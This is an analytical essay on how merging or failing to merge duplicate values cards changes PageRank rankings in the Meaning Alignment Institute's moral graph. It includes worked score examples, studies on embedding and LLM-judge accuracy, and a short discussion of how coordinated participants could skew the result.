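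Two unrelated values are clones if everyone ranks them side by side, so matching judgements aren't enough to make two cards the same value. One of the datasets that Delemazure studied consists of judges' rankings in figure skating, where two skaters can be clones even if one earned the marks with jumps and the other with footwork. If patience with a struggling child and courage in admitting a mistake had identical edges in a moral graph, merging them would delete a value, because a model that followed one would still give different advice from a model that followed the other.

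Matching edges can't be necessary for two cards to describe the same value. Suppose one parenting card lists "moments when the child needs a firm hand" and another lists "moments when the child needs a steady hand". An embedding model would probably place the two close together. But participants may associate "firm" with punishment and agree that a parent who leaves that value behind has become wiser, while seeing nothing to outgrow in "steady". The edges don't show whether participants noticed a real difference, in which case the cards describe two values, or only reacted to a word.

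Chance can also separate true duplicates. Suppose 60% of the population would agree that moving from a certain value to a wiser one is a gain, and that two copies of the card for the less wise value are in the graph. Fifteen people judge each copy against the wiser card. If an edge needs at least eight of the fifteen, each copy gets its edge with a probability of about 0.79, and the probability that one copy gets it and the other doesn't is

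2 × 0.787 × 0.213 ≈ 0.34.

So two identical cards would differ on this edge about one time in three. With 80% support the probability falls below 1%, so the problem mostly affects edges with modest majorities. This calculation understates the problem, because GPT-4 would write a different story for each copy, and participants judge the stories.

Participants also have no way to report that two cards describe the same value. In its account of the 2023 run, the Meaning Alignment Institute lists four possible judgements on a pair: an increase in wisdom, a decrease, an unrelated or parallel concern, and unsure. People shown two versions of one card would probably split across these options, and the institute discards pairs whose answers are too scattered. The duplicates would then have no edge between them, just like two unrelated values.

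### Same choices or same attention

In August 2023, before the run, the Meaning Alignment Institute had a different test in mind. That test would treat two differently worded values as identical if they would lead to the same choices in the same situation.

This test is looser than comparing attentional policies. Suppose one person declines to overstate a claim because the evidence is thin, and another declines because the listener might read too much into it. Both say the same cautious sentence, but they would say different things if the evidence were strong and the listener anxious, so the result depends on which situations the test covers. A test that covered every possible situation would come close to comparing what people attend to, but nobody can run one. The published procedure relies on a list of attentional policies as a practical substitute.

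However, the list is a summary. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, a 2024 critique of several such projects, describes the step from a whole conversation to a few values as "very lossy compression". For example, the participant who accepted the "Religious Adherence" card told the chatbot that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. A Muslim participant could easily have arrived at the same four items, and any comparison of the two cards would then find a perfect match between people who want opposite things on this point.

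### The published procedure

Matching takes place during the interview. The pool of canonical cards starts empty. When the chatbot has finished its questions, the system writes a card for the participant and, before showing it, searches the pool for cards with nearby embeddings. It embeds only the attentional policies, not the title or instructions, so two cards don't become neighbours merely because a model put "honest" in both titles.

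A prompted language model then decides whether any of the neighbours could be the same value. Klingefjord and colleagues list four criteria, and a match has to meet all of them:

1. A person told to follow one card's attentional policies would pay attention to exactly the same things as a person told to follow the other's.
2. Someone who articulated one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
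3. The cards have roughly the same level of detail.
4. The people who articulated the cards would see any difference between the two lists as an oversight, and would agree that both cards should be updated to the same list.

If the model finds a match, the participant sees the canonical card in place of their own and says how well it represents what they care about. If it finds none, the new card joins the pool. Only canonical cards appear in stories and collect votes.

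The model can check the criteria on attention and detail by reading the two cards. It has to guess at the other two, which concern what people would feel or agree to. The new participant then tests part of that guess by checking whether the older card suits them. Nobody asks the person who articulated the older card whether the newer one would suit them as well, or whether they would accept a change to their own card.

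None of the criteria can use wisdom judgements, because matching happens before anyone has judged the new card. The procedure therefore handles the skaters' case well, keeping patience and courage separate however similar their edges turn out to be. It handles the firm and the steady hand less well, because if the model merges those two cards, nobody will ever find out that participants would have ranked them differently.

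The model can reject an unsuitable neighbour that the search returns, but if the search misses a true duplicate, the model never considers it, and the new card enters the pool as a separate value. Klingefjord and colleagues don't say how close a card has to be to count as nearby, or how many neighbours the model sees. The institute's August 2023 plan included further deduplication in the background during the process, which might catch such misses, but the procedure in the paper has no second pass.

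### What the 95% figure measures

After the process, 95% of participants felt their deduplicated value represented them well. Klingefjord and colleagues believe further adjustments, such as using people's approvals to tune the embeddings, could raise this to 99%.

About 485 of the 500 participants reached a card, and the graph has 85 values. If each person articulated one card, the system matched about 400 people to an existing card, and 5% of them, or about 20 people, would have received a card that did not represent them well.

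This is decent evidence that the system seldom gave people a card they would have rejected, but it is no evidence about how often the system failed to merge duplicates. A participant whose card wrongly became a new canonical card never saw the older card it duplicated. If the pool had contained ten versions of the same value, the approval rate might even have been higher, because each person could have received a version closer to their own words. A system that merged nothing would let all participants keep their own cards and would presumably get close to 100% approval.

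To find missed duplicates, researchers would have to show people pairs of canonical cards and ask whether they would accept either one as their own. They could start with the hundred or so closest pairs.

The 95% figure has no baseline, even as a measure of wrong merges. People can feel well represented by a card that isn't quite theirs, particularly if it describes something admirable. A comparison group that received the second-nearest card in the pool would show how much of the 95% is due to the matching.

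### Order of arrival

The pool grows one card at a time, so its final contents depend on who takes the interview first. Suppose three participants articulate these cards, and the model treats two cards as the same value when they share at least two of their three items:

| Card | Attentional policies |
|---|---|
| 1 | limits of the evidence; gaps in one's knowledge; precise wording |
| 2 | gaps in one's knowledge; precise wording; likely misreadings |
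| 3 | precise wording; likely misreadings; room for a reply |

Card 1 matches card 2, and card 2 matches card 3, but cards 1 and 3 share only precise wording and don't match.

If the participants arrive in the order 1-2-3, card 1 enters the empty pool. Card 2 matches it, so the system discards card 2 and shows the second participant card 1. The system then compares card 3 with card 1 alone, finds no match, and adds card 3, so the graph gets two values. If the order is 2-1-3, card 2 enters the pool, the other two both match it, and the graph gets one value. Of the six possible orders, the two that begin with card 2 leave one canonical card, and the other four leave two.

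The order of the cards alone can create a much wider gap in the number of values. Suppose six people each write a card, and one central card matches the other five, which don't match each other. If the central card comes first, it absorbs the other five and the graph has one value. If any other card comes first, the central card is absorbed when it arrives and the graph has five values. In a random order, the chance of ending up with one value is one in six.

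This couldn't happen if matching meant strict identity. If cards 1 and 2 direct attention to exactly the same things, and so do cards 2 and 3, then cards 1 and 3 must do so too. But the criterion on detail only requires that it be "roughly" the same, and a model comparing two differently worded lists will treat them as matching despite some difference. These differences can add up, so that cards 1 and 3 don't match even though each matches card 2. The participants' check doesn't prevent this, because everybody may be content either way. In the order 1-2-3, the second participant may accept card 1, and in the order 2-1-3, the other two may accept card 2.

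Waiting until every interview is over would remove the effect of arrival order, but someone would still have to decide how to handle chains. A rule that joins everything connected by a chain would merge cards 1 and 3, which don't match. A rule that requires every pair in a group to match would have to put card 2 arbitrarily with either card 1 or card 3. Waiting would also change the process for participants, who now see a canonical card during the interview and go on to judge stories about other people's values.

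### How well embeddings find the same view

An embedding search works to the extent that nearby texts express the same thing. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite participants' statements from online deliberations in two ways. One version kept the opinion but changed the words, and the other kept most of the words but reversed the opinion. In one example, the original statement was that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics, and the reversed version took the opposite position on both points. A common embedding model gave the reversed version a similarity of 0.87 to the original, but gave the version with the same opinion only 0.82.

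They made 875 such sets and counted how often each model placed texts with the same opinion closer together than texts with similar wording. Guessing would score 50%. For comparison, they measured how often the models correctly picked which of two real statements a participant had rated higher, by choosing the one closer to the participant's own text.

| Embedding model | Real statements | Reworded against reversed | The same, after retraining |
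|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

Blair and colleagues explain the collapse by splitting similarity into two parts. When a model compares a preferred statement with a less preferred one, the difference between their similarities to the original text is

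Δ_S + Δ_T,

where Δ_S comes from stance and values and Δ_T from wording, style and everything else. The usual measure of similarity gives both terms the same weight. In ordinary discussion the two tend to point the same way, because people who share a view often share a vocabulary, and the model appears to understand preferences. In the rewritten sets they point in opposite directions, and for most of the models Δ_T wins.

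A moral graph is less exposed to this than a debate forum. GPT-4 writes all the cards in one format, so style varies little, and a list of things to attend to rarely has a direct opposite. When the search does retrieve an opposite, the prompted model can reject it. The greater danger is that the search returns cards with similar wording and misses a true duplicate that is worded differently. This may not matter much with 85 values, since the search could return many neighbours. It would matter more in a graph with thousands of values.

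Retraining helps, as the last column shows, but the gain on real statements is small, with Sentence-T5-XL rising from 65.2% to 68.6%. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) reports that the verb indicating which side of an argument to look for had little effect on ordinary models, but that training models to use it made them less precise about the topic.

Fitting a simple adjustment to participants' votes on each topic worked better, reaching 77.6% on real statements and 81.1% on the rewritten ones. About 50 labelled comparisons were enough for it to overtake the general retraining, so tuning embeddings with participants' approvals looks quite practical. It would not settle where to put the cut-off, though. Blair and colleagues tested whether a model orders statements correctly for one person. A fixed definition of "nearby" assumes that a given distance means the same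 thing everywhere, which they did not establish. They also advise against basing binding decisions on such embeddings.

### How well models and people judge a match

The prompted model's task resembles a test in *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o expanded each of 762 opinions from the debate site Kialo into five longer arguments in the style of Reddit comments. A model then read one of these arguments and had to pick its source from all the opinions on that topic. People chose correctly 90.6% of the time, the best model 85.4% and GPT-4o 74.8%.

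Models usually picked the right side of the debate and then confused similar opinions on that side. One argument, that trophy hunting pays for conservation and reinvests in local communities, came from the opinion that hunting helps conservation, but it fits the opinion that hunting benefits local communities almost as well. Values cards on the same question are likely to overlap in this way. The deduplicator also has a harder task, because the test's list always included a right answer, while a new card may match nothing in the pool.

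In a second test, Nie and colleagues mixed several arguments into one paragraph and asked how many distinct opinions it contained. The best model gave the right number 36.2% of the time. On the 47 paragraphs that all twelve models got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high, because the models counted rewordings as separate opinions. The models were of GPT-4o's generation, and current ones would presumably do better. But people got the number right only 44.0% of the time. Part of the difficulty, for people and models alike, is deciding where one opinion ends and the next begins.

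Over-splitting would leave duplicates in a moral graph, but models can also treat different values as the same. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) reports that models sometimes rated themes as completely aligned where people noticed small mismatches. The two errors probably come from different tasks, since a model counting the opinions in a mixed set finds too many differences, while a model assessing a proposed match looks for what the two texts share. Deduplication involves assessing proposed matches, so its errors may not be mostly missed duplicates. The models in that study also agreed with each other more than with people, so a second model is a poor check on the first.

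Comparing texts is not inherently this difficult. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), annotators judged whether two wordings of a factual or mathematical question asked exactly the same thing, and they agreed with an automatic check on 96.9% to 98.0% of 1,072 pairs. Two wordings of such a question are equivalent if the same answer is right for both, but there is no such test for values. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), people and an automatic judge rated how strongly replies emphasised particular values, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. They were rating replies rather than comparing cards, but if a model and its human readers differ this much over how strongly a text expresses a value, they will probably also differ over whether two texts express the same one.

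### Other projects that merged values

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) turned statements from the public into principles for a language model. Several researchers merged similar statements by hand, working independently and then settling their differences by consensus. The paper still lists deduplication among the "researcher degrees of freedom" that could make the final principles less faithful to what the public said. Working independently at least reveals the doubtful cases. In a moral graph, only the participant checks the model's judgment, and only when the model has already proposed a match.

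Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, faced the same problem on a larger scale. They used a language model to label the values that Anthropic's Claude models expressed in 308,210 conversations, which produced 3,307 distinct labels of a few words each. They embedded the labels with all-mpnet-base-v2, the model that scored 8.2% on the rewritten statements, and grouped those that lay close together. Another language model removed duplicate descriptions of the groups. They then assigned labels to groups by randomised sampling, so that processing order would not bias the result. This produced 266 groups, which they combined into 26 larger ones and then into five, editing the names and descriptions by hand.

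Grouping is easier to undo than merging, because it keeps the original labels and anyone can regroup them. It also keeps distinctions that a merger would erase. For example, Huang and colleagues found "patient autonomy" in healthcare and "learner autonomy" in teaching, and treated them as different values. In a moral graph, the context belongs to the edge, so one card on autonomy might cover both.

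In the study's validation, reviewers found that the extracted labels fitted the conversation in 98.8% of cases for the AI's values and 93.8% for users' values. The study did not measure whether reviewers agreed with one another, and a label can fit a conversation while duplicating another label. The ten most common user values include both "clarity", at 2.2% of conversations, and "clear communication", at 1.4%. If these are one value, it could account for up to 3.6% of conversations, depending on how many contain both labels. At 3.6%, it would move "efficiency", now second at 2.6%, to third.

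## What happens when a duplicate is added

If the deduplication step misses a match, a second version of a value enters the pool. GPT-4 then writes stories about both versions, and the ranking treats them as two values. The duplicate can change which edges form, because the same number of judgements is now spread over more pairs. It can also change the PageRank scores even when every edge forms as it should.

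### Which edges form

The Meaning Alignment Institute applied three filters before it drew an edge. The pair needed enough votes. Participants had to agree on the direction, and the institute dropped the edge if a substantial minority thought the move went the other way. The answers also had to have low *entropy*, which measures how widely they spread over the possible answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

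Here pᵢ is the share of participants who gave answer i. With four possible answers, H is 0 if all participants give the same answer and 2 if they split evenly among the four. If 18 of 24 participants say the person became wiser and two choose each of the other three answers, H is about 1.2.

The institute's report gives no cut-off for any of these filters and refers readers to the code, which OpenAI released with the other teams' code from its grant programme. The following example uses a made-up cut-off.

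Suppose a pair of values needs at least ten judgements before it can have an edge. Twenty-four participants judge the move from B to A, and 18 of them call it a gain in wisdom, so the graph has an edge from B to A. Now suppose the pool contains three versions of A, and the 24 judgements divide evenly among them. Each pair gets eight judgements, six of them favourable. Support is still 75% for every pair, but no pair has ten judgements, so B has no edge to any version of A.

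A minimum can prevent a duplicated value from getting edges, but without one, the same number of answers would produce extra edges. If 60% of the population would agree with a move, a majority of 24 participants agrees with a probability of 0.79, and a majority of eight with a probability of 0.59. Each of the three pairs is therefore less likely to get an edge than the single pair was, but together the 24 judgements now produce an average of 1.8 edges instead of 0.8.

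The entropy filter does little to protect against small samples, because they tend to look more unanimous than the population is. An answer that 5% of people would give is missing from 66% of samples of 8, but from only 29% of samples of 24.

How the judgements divide also depends on who reads which story. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants the three stories closest in embedding space to their own value. Someone whose card resembles B might therefore read about moves from B to A₁, A₂ and A₃, and answer the same question three times. In that case the duplicates don't split the judgements, since all 24 participants judge all three pairs. Instead, the two other pairs that these participants would have judged lose those judgements.

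Duplicates also increase the number of pairs that need judging. GPT-4 sorts related values into groups, then writes stories about moving from one value to another within a group. A group of five values has ten possible pairs. Adding two duplicates raises that to 21, but each participant still reads only three stories.

Duplicates could hide the evidence for one of the institute's main findings. The institute reported that Republicans and Democrats often start from different values and agree that some third value is wiser than either. To confirm this, it searched the data for cases where a Republican had voted for one value, a Democrat for another, and both had judged the same third value wiser. If the third value exists in two versions, Republicans may read stories that lead to one and Democrats stories that lead to the other. The search would then find no common value, although the two groups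 agree.

GPT-4 writes stories throughout the run, so a duplicate added late has less time than the original to collect votes. It will often have only some of the original's edges.

### Two copies of the leading value

In the seven-value example, A supersedes B, C and D and scores 3.55b, where b is the base score that every value receives. X supersedes E and F and scores 2.7b. Suppose the graph contains two versions of A, called A₁ and A₂, and participants judge every pair, with the same result for both versions. B, C and D now each have two outgoing edges, so each sends half of what it passes on to A₁ and half to A₂:

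score(A₁) = score(A₂) = b(1 + 0.85 × 3/2) = 2.275b

X still scores 2.7b and wins. (The base score b is a little smaller than before, because more cards share the same total, but this lowers all scores in the same proportion.)

PageRank therefore fails Tideman's criterion, as adapted to graphs. A₁ and A₂ are clones because they have the same edges to and from every other value. Either one ranks first if the other is left out, but neither does if both are included. This vote splitting happens even though every participant who compared A with B, C or D would give the same answer about either version.

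A duplicate with only some of the edges does less damage:

| Cards with edges to both A₁ and A₂ | A₁ | A₂ | X | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55b | b | 2.7b | A₁ |
| B | 3.125b | 1.425b | 2.7b | A₁ |
| B and C | 2.7b | 1.85b | 2.7b | Tie between A₁ and X |
| B, C and D | 2.275b | 2.275b | 2.7b | X |

In each row, the cards that don't lead to both versions lead only to A₁. A minimum number of votes can therefore protect A if the original gets its edges early and the duplicate arrives too late to get enough votes for its own edges. The same minimum hurts A if both versions enter early and neither gets enough votes.

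When both versions of A have all three edges, they score 4.55b together, which is 37% of the total, compared with 32% for A alone. Their combined score is higher because the second card adds its own base score, but A loses first place to X because the two versions split evenly what B, C and D pass on. If the model follows only the top card, it will follow X. If its training uses the whole ranking, the training data will contain two comparisons that place X above A, one for each version.

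More generally, suppose n cards lead to a value and to nothing else, and the value exists in k versions with identical edges. If none of these n cards has any incoming edges, each version scores

b(1 + d × n/k),

where d is the damping factor. A rival with m edges of the same kind scores b(1 + d × m), so it wins whenever m is greater than n/k. A single duplicate can thus unseat any value that has fewer than twice as many incoming edges as its closest rival.

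X wins here for any d above zero. Lowering d would shrink X's lead over the two copies of A, and at zero all values would tie. In this respect d works much like the adjustable setting in the Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 design. A plain count of incoming edges would give each copy of A three and X two, so A falls behind X because PageRank divides the scores.

A duplicate can also reorder other values while leaving the same value on top. Suppose three cards lead only to P, five lead to both P and Q, and two lead only to R. P scores 5.675b, Q scores 3.125b and R scores 2.7b. If P gets a duplicate with the same edges, the five shared cards have three outgoing edges each, so Q receives a third of what each card passes on instead of half. The two copies of P still lead with 3.69b each, but Q falls to 2.42b, below R, even though nobody has changed their mind about Q or R.

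### An edge between the copies

So far there has been no edge between A₁ and A₂. But GPT-4 writes its stories about related values, and A₁ and A₂ describe the same value, so it may well write a story about someone who moves from A₁ to A₂. If A₂ is worded slightly better, a majority of participants might agree that the person became wiser.

A₁ then passes 85% of its score to A₂:

score(A₂) = b(1 + 0.85 × 3/2 + 0.85 × 2.275) = 4.21b

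This is more than the 3.55b that A had on its own. A₂ gets back most of the score that went to A₁, plus most of A₁'s base score.

The result therefore depends on whether GPT-4 writes this story and enough participants find it convincing. Without the edge, both copies of A lose to X, but with it, A₂ beats X by a larger margin than A did. Yet which wording of A is better has no bearing on whether A is wiser than X.

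In this example, A's group wins both with a single card and with two cards joined by an edge, so the criterion holds. But the same mechanism can also change the winner. Suppose A has one card and X has three, with edges from E and F to each version, from X₁ to X₂ and from X₂ to X₃. The scores are:

- X₁: b(1 + 0.85 × 2/3) = 1.57b
- X₂: 1.57b + 0.85 × 1.57b = 2.90b
- X₃: 1.57b + 0.85 × 2.90b = 4.03b

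X₃ beats A's score of 3.55b, although X would lose with a single card. This is teaming, because X wins only with its duplicates. One duplicate would not be enough here, since the better of two versions scores only 3.42b.

The effect would be far larger if duplicates could point to each other. If A₁ and A₂ each had an edge to the other, in addition to the edges from B, C and D, their score s would satisfy

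s = 2.275b + 0.85s,

which gives 15.17b for each. The institute's rules should prevent this, because it draws no edge where people disagree about the direction or where the edge would create a loop. Klingefjord and colleagues also left the one cycle they found out of the ranking, which blocks this kind of inflation.

### Copies of a value further down

Now leave A alone and add two more versions of E, each with an edge to X. Four cards lead to X instead of two, so its score rises to

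b(1 + 0.85 × 4) = 4.4b

and it beats A. With only one extra version of E, A and X would tie at 3.55b.

E gains nothing from the duplicates, since each of its versions has only the base score. They help the value that people consider wiser than E. Tideman's condition on clones holds, because no version of E wins with or without the duplicates, but his condition on outsiders fails, because removing the extra versions of E makes A win instead of X. His example for Copeland's rule works in much the same way. A plain count of incoming edges would have the same fault.

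These are the results for the seven-value example and its variations:

| Graph | Best version of A | Best version of X | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One card per value | 3.55b | 2.7b | A |
| Two versions of A, no edge between them | 2.275b | 2.7b | X |
| Two versions of A, edge from A₁ to A₂ | 4.21b | 2.7b | A |
| Three versions of X, joined in a chain | 3.55b | 4.03b | X |
| Three versions of E | 3.55b | 4.4b | X |

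Whether a duplicate helps or hurts depends on where its edges lead. Every new card receives a base score b and passes 85% of it to the values above. So if a value has one outgoing edge, each duplicate with the same edges raises the next value's score by 0.85b. If the values further up the chain also have one outgoing edge each, the next two gain 0.72b and 0.61b. This holds however many edges lead to the duplicated value, because the copies divide the incoming score and then pass it to the same place. A value at the top has no outgoing edges, so duplicating it only divides its incoming score. If A had an edge to a wiser value W, a duplicate of A would lower A's score and raise W's.

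The 2023 graph contains a real pair of this kind in its branch about religion. One is the "Religious Adherence" card, and the other is the branch's winning value, "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT would consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Suppose three participants had described religious adherence in ways that the deduplicator failed to match, and others had judged faith-anchored growth wiser than each version. Faith-anchored growth would then have gained score from participants who had asked for a different value.

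Missed duplicates could also bring back the popularity count that Klingefjord and colleagues reject. The deduplicator has more chances to miss a match when more people describe a value. If it misses 5% of matches, a value that 60 people describe gets about three extra cards, while a value that ten people describe probably gets none. If the popular value has an edge to a wiser one, its extra cards raise the wiser one. If the popular value is at the top, its extra cards lower it, unless an edge forms between it and them. So popularity would have an unintended effect on the ranking, and the direction would depend on the value's position in the graph.

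Klingefjord and colleagues do not report a test of how duplicates affect their ranking. One would be easy to run, because the institute's repository includes an export of the graph. Researchers could copy each of the 85 values in turn, once with an edge to the original and once without, then recompute the scores and count how often the top value in a context changes. The test would probably find many changes, because values in the 2023 graph average only about 1.2 incoming edges, so many top values probably lead by no more than one or two edges.

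### Adding cards on purpose

Website owners have long exploited PageRank by creating many pages whose only purpose is to link to the page they want to promote, an arrangement called a link farm. Each new page adds a base score and passes most of it to the promoted page, just as the extra versions of E do for X. Computer scientists call the more general trick of gaining influence by creating many false identities a *Sybil attack*.

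On the web, the promoted page can increase the effect by linking back. Suppose k pages have no other incoming links and link only to X, and X links only to them. The score that X sends out comes back to it after two steps, reduced by a factor of 0.85², so X scores

b(1 + 0.85k)/(1 − 0.85²),

or about 3.6 times what it would score without the return links. The rule against loops takes this option away in a moral graph. An attacker there also has a harder task than the owner of a link farm, because a new card has to pass the deduplicator, GPT-4 has to write a suitable story about it, and enough participants have to agree with the story.

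But the way the 2023 run assigned stories would make the last step easier for a coordinated group, because participants mostly read stories about values close to their own. Suppose ten people all describe A in the same unusual words. If the deduplicator doesn't recognise the first of these cards, it becomes a new canonical card, A₂, and the other nine cards are probably matched to it. All ten people are then likely to read stories about A₂. If they read three stories each, they give 30 judgements, which is enough for edges from B, C and D to A₂ when the minimum is ten judgements per edge. X would then win the seven-value example.

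These ten people might all sincerely hold A and believe it wiser than B, C and D, and they would still make it lose by agreeing with everyone else. A group that wanted X to win could do this on purpose. It could also add two versions of E and vote for an edge from each to X, which would take about twenty people under the same minimum, since each edge needs ten votes and each person might get only one of the two stories.

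The institute argues that a moral graph resists manipulation because the chatbot keeps asking people what they really care about, which makes a marketing slogan unlikely to get in. This may well keep out slogans, but it doesn't protect against duplicates, which can be thoughtful, detailed and sincere. A duplicate does damage only because the graph already contains the same value. Klingefjord and colleagues claim robustness only for well-meaning participants and leave sophisticated bad actors to later work.

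In 2023 the risk was small, because the institute recruited participants through Prolific and a group would have struggled to get ten members into a sample of 500. However, the institute hopes that taking part in a moral graph could someday be as widespread as voting. If participation were open, a group could send as many members as it liked, and they could agree on the wording of their cards beforehand.

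## What happens when values are merged or removed

A stricter deduplicator could stop the ten people who describe A in unusual words from creating a duplicate. It would also merge more cards that only look alike, and a merger, like a duplicate, can change the winner.

In the examples below, a merged card takes over all the edges of the cards it replaces, and edges that then connect the same two cards in the same direction become one. This simplifies the published procedure, which merges cards during the interview, before anyone has judged them. The examples assume that participants would judge the merged card the same way as each original.

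### Merging superseded values

In the seven-value example, A scores 3.55b thanks to its edges from B, C and D, and X scores 2.7b. If the deduplicator merges B and C, A has only two incoming edges left, and its score falls to

b(1 + 0.85 × 2) = 2.7b,

which is a tie with X. If D goes into the same card, A falls to 1.85b and X wins. Nobody has touched A or X, and nobody thinks less of A than before.

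Whether the merger is a mistake depends on what B, C and D are. If they are three wordings of one value, A's lead came from duplicates, and the merger corrects the ranking. If they are patience, honesty and courage, participants judged A wiser than three different values, and the merger discards two of those findings. The scores are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one applies.

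*A continuous rating method for preferential voting. The complete case* (2009) turns Tideman's idea into a standard for mergers. If every voter treats a set of options alike, merging the set into one option should leave the collective ranking otherwise unchanged. PageRank fails this standard too. B, C and D are clones in the graph sense because they have the same edges, yet merging them moves X past A.

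Weighting each edge by its number of supporters would not fix this. Suppose fifteen people judged each of the three moves to A, so the merged card's edge has 45 judgements. The usual weighted version of PageRank divides the score a card passes on among its outgoing edges in proportion to their weights. If a card has only one outgoing edge, that edge carries all of the score passed on, whether it has 15 judgements or 45.

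Merging values from different branches can add a claim to the graph that no participant made. If the deduplicator merges D, which leads to A, with E, which leads to X, the new card has edges to both A and X and splits its score between them. A then scores 3.125b and X scores 2.275b, so A still ranks above X. But the graph now implies that people who hold E would become wiser by moving to A.

### A chain of three values

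Suppose participants agree that Q is wiser than P and that R is wiser than Q, but nobody has compared P with R. The 2023 graph has a similar sequence. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, participants thought that helping someone find a mentor or explore the options was better than giving them a bulleted list of viewpoints, and that helping them think critically about those viewpoints was better still.

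The scores in the chain are the same as for Alice, Betty and Carla. These are the results of removing or merging its values:

| Change | Scores afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | P: b, Q: 1.85b, R: 2.57b |
| Remove Q | P: b, R: b |
| Merge P and Q | merged card: b, R: 1.85b |
| Merge Q and R | P: b, merged card: 1.85b |
| Merge P and R, then drop the cycle | merged card: b, Q: b |

R loses the most when Q is removed. Its score drops to that of a card nobody has compared with anything, because it loses Q's support and also P's, which reached it only through Q. A rival with a single incoming edge scores 1.85b, so removing Q would move that rival from below R to above it.

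Tideman's criterion doesn't cover this case, because Q isn't a clone of P or R. An election would handle the removal better, because a voter who ranks R above Q and Q above P still ranks R above P when Q is struck from the ballot. In a moral graph, participants never compared P and R directly, so removing Q also removes the link between them. Someone could repair the chain by drawing an edge from P to R, which would bring R back to 1.85b. But no participant has judged that move, and in a longer chain each further removal would add another edge based only on inference.

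Deleting superseded values can change how the remaining values rank, even though a model that follows only the top card would never use the deleted ones. In the seven-value example, deleting B, C, D, E and F leaves A and X tied at b, because superseded values account for every difference between the scores.

If Q and R are merged, the edge between them would run from a card to itself, so it disappears. The graph then loses the judgement that R is wiser than Q, which is the kind of information a moral graph exists to record. If Q's card arrived first, its wording stands for both, and the model may follow a value that participants would have called superseded.

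Mergers of this kind are probably the most likely mistakes, because the wiser of two values tends to resemble the other. When GPT-4 writes its stories, it looks for pairs that could be versions of each other. Klingefjord and colleagues also say that a wiser value may correct "an error or omission" in the old one, while one of their criteria for merging two cards is that people would regard any difference between them as an oversight. Suppose R lists the same three attentional policies as Q and adds a fourth, and the person who articulated Q agrees that it belongs there. The missing policy could be seen as an oversight in Q, which is a reason to merge the cards and list all four policies, or as an omission that R corrects, which is a reason to draw an edge. Under a strict reading of the criterion that both cards must direct attention to exactly the same things, the cards should stay separate.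 If a model applies it loosely, it will merge them, and nobody will get to judge whether R is wiser.

Merging P with R would create a cycle, because the merged card would have an edge to Q and an edge from Q. Such a merge is plausible, since people sometimes outgrow a view and later return to a better version of it. In the institute's example, the cards for the bulleted list and the critical thinking might share much of their vocabulary because both are about viewpoints.

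In the case study, Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the edges of the one cycle they found. If they did the same here, both cards' scores would fall to b, and the graph would lose two judgements that participants had agreed on. If the program instead applied the institute's rule against loops one edge at a time, the result would depend on which edge came first. Q would win with 1.85b if the edge to Q came first, and the merged card would win with the same score if the edge to the merged card did.

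This cycle appears because one card stands for two values, and it would appear even if every participant agreed with both judgements. It does not come from a conflict of interest, the cause of cycles predicted in the paper. Anyone who finds a cycle in a moral graph should therefore check the cards behind each node before concluding that people are divided.

### Which error does more harm

A deduplicator with a looser test for sameness misses fewer duplicates but makes more false mergers. Research on networks of people has measured both errors. Fegley and Torvik (2013), in *Has Large-Scale Named-Entity Network Analysis Been Resting on a Flawed Assumption?*, used records of biomedical papers and US patents in which an algorithm had already matched names to people. They then deliberately introduced errors by splitting people whose names appeared in several forms and merging people who shared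 a surname and initials, such as Julia A. Kenniston and Jon A. Kenniston.

Splitting had little effect on the network of co-authors, but lumping, which treats each name as one person, distorted it badly. The rate at which two co-authors of the same person had also written together fell from 0.265 to 0.066, partly because lumping creates hubs, single nodes with the connections of several people, most of whom have never worked with each other.

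Wrongly merging two values can also create a hub in a moral graph. Suppose the seven-value example also has a value Y that supersedes four other cards and leads with a score of 4.4b. If the deduplicator wrongly merges A and X, the merged card has five incoming edges and scores 5.25b, so it beats Y, although neither A nor X would have done so alone.

Still, the finding doesn't carry over directly. Identifying biomedical authors by name alone reduced their number from 3.17 million to 2.18 million. Each split adds a node and each lump removes one, so lumping errors outnumbered splitting errors by about a million, which may partly explain why lumping looked worse. Fegley and Torvik also measured the shape of whole networks, not the order in which an algorithm ranks the nodes.

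Missed duplicates can be serious too. In *Impact of Entity Disambiguation Errors on Social Network Properties*, Diesner, Evans and Kim (2015) found that failing to merge one person's email addresses makes an organisation look larger and less coherent than it is, whereas merging different scientists with similar names makes a field look more tightly knit. They studied emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, whose chairman, Kenneth Lay, had 26 addresses. An analyst who treated each address as a person would see him as 26 minor figures.

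Missing a duplicate of a leading value in a moral graph and falsely merging the values it supersedes lower its score by similar amounts. Missing a duplicate of A that has all the same edges lowers A's score from 3.55b to 2.275b. Falsely merging B and C, two of the three values A supersedes, lowers it from 3.55b to 2.7b, and falsely merging all three lowers it to 1.85b.

The deduplicator's missed matches are easier to find and undo than its mistaken merges. When it misses a match, both cards stay in the graph, and anyone who reads all 85 can notice the resemblance and combine them later, along with the judgements about each. When it merges two different values, one of the cards never appears in a story, so participants never judge it. Repairing that error takes new stories and new participants, and nothing in the finished graph shows that anything is missing. That seems a good reason to keep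 doubtful pairs apart at first, even though a small number of judgements is then divided among more cards.

### Whose wording survives

When the system merges two cards, it must also choose which text will represent both. The published method keeps the card that arrived first. If ten people submit the same value and one of them describes it best, that person's card has a one in ten chance of being kept.

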